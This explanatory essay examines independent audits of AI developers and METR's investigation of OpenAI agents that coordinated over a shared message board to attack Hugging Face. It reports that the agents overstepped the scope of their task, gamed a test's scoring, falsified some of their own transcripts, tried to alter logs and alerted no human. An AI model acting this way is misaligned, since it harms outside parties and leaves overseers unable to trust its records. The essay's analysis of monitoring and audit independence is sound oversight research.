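Redactions are easier to allow for because readers can see that something is missing, but readers still have to trust METR's opinion of how much the missing material matters. The six evaluators work under binding agreements, and the rest of METR's staff have no part in the work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR's other experts from checking the hidden evidence for mistakes.

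A report without redactions may also leave out important evidence. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report contained no redactions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not examine whether omitting it was appropriate.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", although Anthropic and Accenture were still working out the details. Reuters later reported that all of Anthropic's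 partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access.

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic wants pooled or government sources to fund such work in the long run.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. The two had already formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies, and Accenture said it would train about 30,000 of its staff on the model. It also planned to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of its developers, which Amodei called the tool's largest deployment. Accenture could therefore lose sales as well as its evaluation contract if it found Claude unsafe. iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude* describes a similar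 deal between Accenture and OpenAI, so Accenture would have a comparable conflict of interest if it evaluated OpenAI.

On September 18, the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in an open letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. In October, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reported that more than 200 people had signed what appears to be the same letter, and that they also asked for broad access and protection against retaliation.

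Accenture does not seem to meet the second condition. Nothing suggests that its fee depends on a favourable result, but a company that wants to keep a large customer still has an incentive to reach the result that customer prefers.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic expected METR to use its own funds. But critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties could make METR too lenient, but it stands to lose much less money from an unfavourable report than Accenture does.

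### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that the company would give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside evaluations that give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a security hole that somebody could exploit. But if the final report describes only the repaired system, readers can't learn what the company's own checks missed.

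On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The first three have narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

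The third claim is especially sensitive to how OpenAI selects the evidence. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access that included its monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. But flagged behaviour does not include attempts the monitors missed. To support the claim, Apollo would also have to search ordinary logs, or a random sample of them.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's log, but if it found no log, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or misunderstood remarks, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish employees' accounts, which an auditor needs most when the written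 record is incomplete. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an account, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about such models. A favourable public report would therefore give readers no information about those models. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

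Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. In his report on Theresienstadt, Rossel could also have stated what access he was refused and how that affected his conclusions.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Redactions in narrow categories |
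| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm staff statements that Apollo cannot establish itself |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself called the scope less expansive than METR had proposed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but a good result there would be little evidence about the company's other runs.

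Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models as they compute. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The assessment may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that outside researchers criticised the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved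 in advance.

### Employees who talk to auditors

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI did not specify which communications it meant and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job.

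Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the stated reason a pretext. The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

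OpenAI said all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that the company also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not publish details. It said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

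Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements, because each side has an interest in its own version and the two versions partly overlap. OpenAI may sincerely believe that some conversations with evaluators broke its rules, and the researchers may be right that it would have overlooked this in less critical employees. Written reasons, or a review by someone who could see the messages, would help much more than further statements from either side.

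But whoever is right, other employees who don't know which conversation led to a dismissal are safest saying less to every evaluator. OpenAI's history may also make them cautious. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, reported in 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose shares that were probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped these terms after the report. A month later, current and former employees complained in an open letter that the industry lacked protection for whistle-blowers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

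Auditors need to talk to employees mainly to learn about things that are missing from the files. Suppose 20 employees know about an alarming test that nobody recorded, so it doesn't appear in any document the auditor receives. Each employee has an independent 10 percent chance of mentioning it if the auditor talks to them. If he talks to all 20, he has an 88 percent chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). If fear reduces each employee's chance of mentioning it to 2 percent, the auditor's chance falls to 33 percent. If the employees are as open as before but the company lets him meet only three of them, his chance is 27 percent.

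Apollo's terms could have both effects. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who fears the company is unlikely to continue the conversation after that.

### Access that a company cannot refuse

All of these arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent reviews. According to RBC-Ukraine, the accord contains no clear instructions on how to conduct them. OpenAI can therefore present its pilot as support for the accord even though the pilot offers less than Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI did present it that way.

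Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or remove them after an unwelcome report. An AI company that grants access voluntarily can decline to renew it, so an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to be careful, as Harrison did in Moscow.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself, including through access to their source code. It can appoint independent experts to help. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fines make omissions risky, but the Commission still has to discover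 them, and it may keep what it learns confidential.

Lawsuits are another way to obtain records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In such a case, the state can ask the court to order the company to hand over internal documents and let its employees testify under oath. Such evidence usually comes long after the events and covers only matters relevant to the dispute.

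Mandatory audits of AI developers are due to begin in Illinois in 2028. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses the auditors and which records the auditors can demand. Wirecard's audits were also mandatory, but the company could choose its auditor.

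## Logs and reports written by the AI systems under audit

An auditor with a legal right to every log must still decide how far to trust them. An AI agent writes much of the record of its own work, including its chain of thought, and its actions can affect other parts of that record. The logs are also often too long for people to read, so the auditor may rely on another AI model's summary.

Both problems arose in the investigation of the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on the investigation at OpenAI's offices for six days with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

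### The incident and the questions in scope

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a shared internal system.

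About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

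OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, the one most likely to produce an answer that partly blamed the test.

OpenAI also chose the period, from June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the shared system on June 26, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. But OpenAI had also said publicly that its agents had used such message boards in training since May, and that they continued to break into its own systems after July 13. The investigation's scope excluded both matters, as well as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training,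 and whether the agents had attacked anyone else for other reasons. Readers therefore can't tell from the investigation whether that period was exceptional.

Even within the agreed period, nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI had replaced the shared system with a fresh copy on July 6, and said this erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

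### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators had planned a single visit, from July 29 to 31. They began with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files. The investigators eventually identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

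OpenAI had collected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. A search like this finds agents that did what the company already knew about, but it can easily miss agents that did something else.

On their second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators used the message board to test how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one, much as a financial auditor starts from delivery notes to find unlisted debts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI later traced three more. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for matches the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30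 percent of the activity.

METR had already proposed a broader dataset on August 3, but offered to publish without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial time. After the tests, OpenAI invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts. This time it used a simple rule and selected every ExploitGym run by the two models between July 7 and 13 that mentioned the board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

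The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and identified the probable author of six more. If the agents in the new dataset had written only 95 percent of the messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 of the 100 would have been about 4 percent. METR's estimate that these agents accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity is therefore reasonable. Small parts of many transcripts were missing, so the dataset covered a little over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

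This test can't find agents that never used the main board. Some agents also exchanged information elsewhere, although the investigators' searches suggested this was a small minority of the traffic. Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by then they had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. However, it had no transcripts from the days after July 13, when agents would have had the best opportunity.

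After the second visit, the investigators were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could see who had written and read particular messages, and follow projects involving hundreds of agents. They also learnt that some of the transcripts were unreliable.

### What the agents wrote about themselves

Agents had made small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed several cases. All the falsifications it found were obvious, and it could not rule out subtler ones.

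METR argues that if agents had falsified transcripts much more ambitiously, it would probably also have found some cases of intermediate severity. This is a fairly good argument from silence, since the agents often used the board to tell one another about their progress. But the investigators did not thoroughly search the board for claims of more ambitious falsification.

The agents seem to have been more candid in their chain of thought. A search found no agents that planned to disguise their reasoning, and many agents wrote openly about cheating. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" and then decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. An admission like this is strong evidence that the agent recognized the limits of its task.

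The absence of incriminating reasoning is harder to interpret. The investigators found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. The agents may have given little thought to human readers, or the search may have missed the reasoning that mentioned them.

### When an AI model reads the logs

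Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Reading one million tokens would take a person about 50 hours at an ordinary speed, so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years. METR therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. OpenAI gave METR free use of the model, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check.

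The investigators examined the evidence using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it.

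The agents also made simpler mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident that they would have recognised one.

Some of the agents' work was easier to check because it had a known right answer. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions for comparison. No similar test exists for a summary of why an agent joined the attack, so readers have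 more reason to trust the sequence of events than the account of motives.

References to evidence do not make an AI-written summary reliable either. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with 60 passages from AI policy documents. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote an audit report on each passage under ten conditions, each with different evidence. Some of this evidence described what happened inside another model as it processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo deliberately supplied such evidence from the wrong case.

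The model cited about as much evidence when the evidence came from another case, averaging 9.65 citations per report instead of 10.13. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence high scores for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The model could still read the policy passage, so it often reached a sound conclusion and then supported it with irrelevant material. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak.

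Larger models may do better, and interpreting a short policy passage is very different from investigating a cyberattack. Still, Yoo's experiment gives auditors a reason to open a sample of the records cited in an AI-written report and check that they concern the right case and support the claim.

### Findings with more than one kind of record

The investigators' conclusions about the Hugging Face attack rest on quite different amounts of evidence.

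| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents coordinated through the message board | The messages, and transcripts of agents that wrote and read them |
| Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 | Transcripts, messages and Hugging Face's own account |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts, which GPT-5.6 Sol classified |
| The agents mainly wanted information about the scoring program | Their reasoning and their messages to one another |
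| No agent alerted a human | A search of the transcripts by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI did not intend to release the research model | OpenAI's statement |

The evidence of coordination is strong because a message could leave traces in the writer's transcript, on the board and in the transcripts of the agents that read it. If an agent falsified its own transcript, that would not change the other records. But OpenAI supplied all the records, so they are not independent of the company.

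Hugging Face, a company outside OpenAI, reported cutting off access on July 13, and the transcripts and messages show agents discovering that their stolen credentials no longer worked. Hugging Face had its own interest in how the attack looked, but it is hard to see how that could have led the agents to make matching complaints in OpenAI's logs.

The records are good evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve, partly because the messages had a practical purpose. An agent that wanted others to look for details of the scoring program had to ask them to. But the reasoning and the messages came from the same models, so they could share a misunderstanding. The agents assumed that the scoring program they were trying to deceive would check how they had solved their tasks, but METR understood from OpenAI that it did not.

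The claim that no agent alerted a human is less certain. The search found three to six agents that considered sending an alert, and none that sent one. Anyone who received a warning should also have a record of it, so OpenAI and Hugging Face could check this finding against their own incoming messages.

### Whether the terms were acceptable

A critic can object that OpenAI chose the period, agreed to the questions in advance, selected the data and then edited the result. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's later agreement with Anthropic limits redactions to narrow categories.

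The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 passages word for word, so they paraphrased others. It withheld some quantities and some information about how it had trained and used the research model. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

Critics can also point to a footnote in the report, where METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

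METR said it stood by its substantive claims despite these pressures. It had taken no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. It said OpenAI had not, except where the report noted it. METR also praised OpenAI for answering questions and providing more data than originally planned.

The defence is convincing on the main facts. OpenAI had no obligation to admit the investigators, and the data it added led to damaging findings, including the falsified transcripts. METR also published its methods and many of its own mistakes. But a reader can't tell which judgement calls would have gone differently under other terms. The counts of agents and messages therefore deserve more confidence than the report's tone or its praise for OpenAI.

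The defence also does little to answer the objection about scope. METR could be right about everything it examined and still leave out the most important facts about how the agents behaved before and after the attack.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. That report drew on the investigation, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

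### Grading an auditor's independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Keele University computer scientists Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. People usually describe an auditor as either independent or not. The proposal covers both audits of AI agents and audits by them.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and auditee share | How the evidence is protected |
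|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model version, tools and hosting | It is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The provider keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | An outside witness can expose later changes |
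| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI components, and separate routes to the data | Protected hardware also guards against fabrication at the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scale grades. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor, who then uses the auditee's model to read the agent's account of itself. The auditor gets 3 on the first scale and 0 on the other two, so the overall grade is 0.

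Someone who wants an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness. A controlled auditor can approve anything, an auditor with the auditee's blind spots will miss the same faults, and an honest auditor can reach a false conclusion from altered evidence. If the grades were averaged, a high grade for control could hide a complete failure elsewhere.

By this standard, the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack were more independent than their tools. METR took no fee but had no enforceable right of access, which places it at about 2 on the first scale. GPT-5.6 Sol had everything in common with the attacking agents that ran on the same model, which suggests a 0. For agents on the research model, the grade could be at most 1, because Ghanem and Al-Bander do not allow a higher grade when the auditee withholds details of its components.

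This probably understates the investigation, because the investigators also read selected passages themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a human who repeats an important check shares none of the model's components. But people could check only a small part of the analysis.

The transcripts were logs kept by OpenAI, so they would normally get a 1 for evidence. That grade is appropriate only if an agent cannot alter such a log without detection. The July transcripts show why an auditor should test this condition, since an agent can influence what enters a log even when a company keeps it on its own systems.

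### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each have a probability p of missing a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's. If ρ is 1, they always miss the same faults. With equal miss rates, the correlation is defined as:

ρ = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranging this gives the probability that a fault escapes both reviewers:

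P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults and their errors are independent, 4 percent of faults will get past both (0.2² = 0.04). If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.9, 18.4 percent will get past both (0.04 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.184).

Out of 1,000 faults, the first reviewer would miss 200. An independent second reviewer would find 160 of these and leave 40. A second reviewer whose errors are strongly correlated with the first's would find only 16 and leave 184. An auditor who compared only the individual accuracy of these two second reviewers would see no difference between them.

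Ghanem and Al-Bander use a related formula for larger groups. If n reviewers have the same pairwise correlation, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In a 2026 study, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. At a correlation of 0.9, an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth only 1.1 independent votes. The nine judges were rating AI-generated text, so their correlation may not apply to audits.

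Using a model from another company should usually reduce the correlation between the models' errors, but may not remove it. In a 1986 experiment on ordinary software, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs people wrote independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some problems are harder than others, so reviewers with nothing in common may still miss the same ones.

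### Tamper-evident logs and their limits

Auditors can protect a log against later changes with cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The computer combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code represents the entire log. The operator regularly sends this code to an outside witness.

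If someone later rewrites a record, the log no longer matches the code that the witness holds. An auditor can confirm that a particular record is in a log of a million records using only about 20 other fingerprints, without recalculating everything. He can also check that each new version of the log extends the previous one, which would expose deletions.

This would earn grade 2 for evidence if the operator also signs the records, though the provider could still have invented a record before sealing it. For grade 3, either the agent must run in protected hardware that certifies which program produced the record, or the auditor needs a mathematical proof of how the model produced its output. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider such proofs currently impractical for the largest models. Protected hardware can have flaws, and its certificate shows which program ran but not whether the program behaved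 well.

If OpenAI had sealed its logs in this way, METR could have checked that nobody changed the transcripts between the attack and the visit. But sealing a transcript that an agent had already falsified would only have preserved the false version. Valid seals on the first 285 or so transcripts also would not have shown METR that together they contained less than a third of the relevant activity.

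Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn measured a similar problem in his firm's records of public web pages. The firm's program stopped reading each page at 8,388,608 bytes. It returned exactly that amount for 74 addresses, so it had probably recorded only the beginning of those pages. Each fingerprint was correct for the part the program had read, and the records could be incomplete without anyone having tampered with them.

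Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore adopted his proposal that every important record should come with a statement of its scope. The statement gives the population the record came from, whether the observation finished, and what was left out and why. Without one, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record covers. They keep this statement separate from the grade, because better protection against tampering cannot make up for missing material.

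OpenAI's final selection of transcripts came close to this. OpenAI gave METR the dates, the models and the exact search term, so METR could understand what the search would leave out. The first selection relied on a list of suspicious signs, which made its omissions much harder to understand.

### Results from a model, not from audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modeled how well different kinds of audit might work, using assumed values rather than field data. They imagined an agent that checks a company's purchases and considered four possible failures: an attacker hides instructions in a supplier's note, the agent misses a duplicate invoice, an operator rewrites the log, or the agent colludes with the AI auditor.

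One hypothetical audit uses an internal team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's ordinary logs. In a mathematical model of this audit, it finds and reports 5.9 percent of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices that the original agent missed, and none of the other two kinds of fault. The first figure is low because the calculation assumes that 90 percent of a reviewer's misses have a cause it shares with the original agent, and that the internal team reports only 60 percent of what it finds. Over the range of assumptions judged plausible, that figure varies from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The audit finds none of the other two kinds of fault because ordinary logs are assumed to contain no usable trace of them.

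In two other imaginary audits, an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family finds and reports 8.9 percent of its worst type of fault, while an internal team with unrelated AI components and well-protected evidence reaches 51.6 percent. The internal team does better even though it is assumed to report a smaller share of its findings. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would stay ahead unless it reported less than about a tenth of what it found. A company determined to suppress bad news could easily push its team below that level.

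The calculations also show a weakness in using the lowest grade as the overall grade. The internal team gets an overall grade of 1, but does better in the model than an audit with grade 2 on every scale, which reaches 45.8 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. A 2 for control and a 2 for shared components have no common unit, so the lowest grade is more reliable for finding where an audit is weak than for ranking audits.

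The model leaves out false alarms and anything a human team finds on its own. To replace the assumed values, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in test agents and counting the faults that auditors with different grades find. They recommend including groups of at least three reviewers, because results from pairs cannot show whether there are faults that every reviewer of the same kind would miss.
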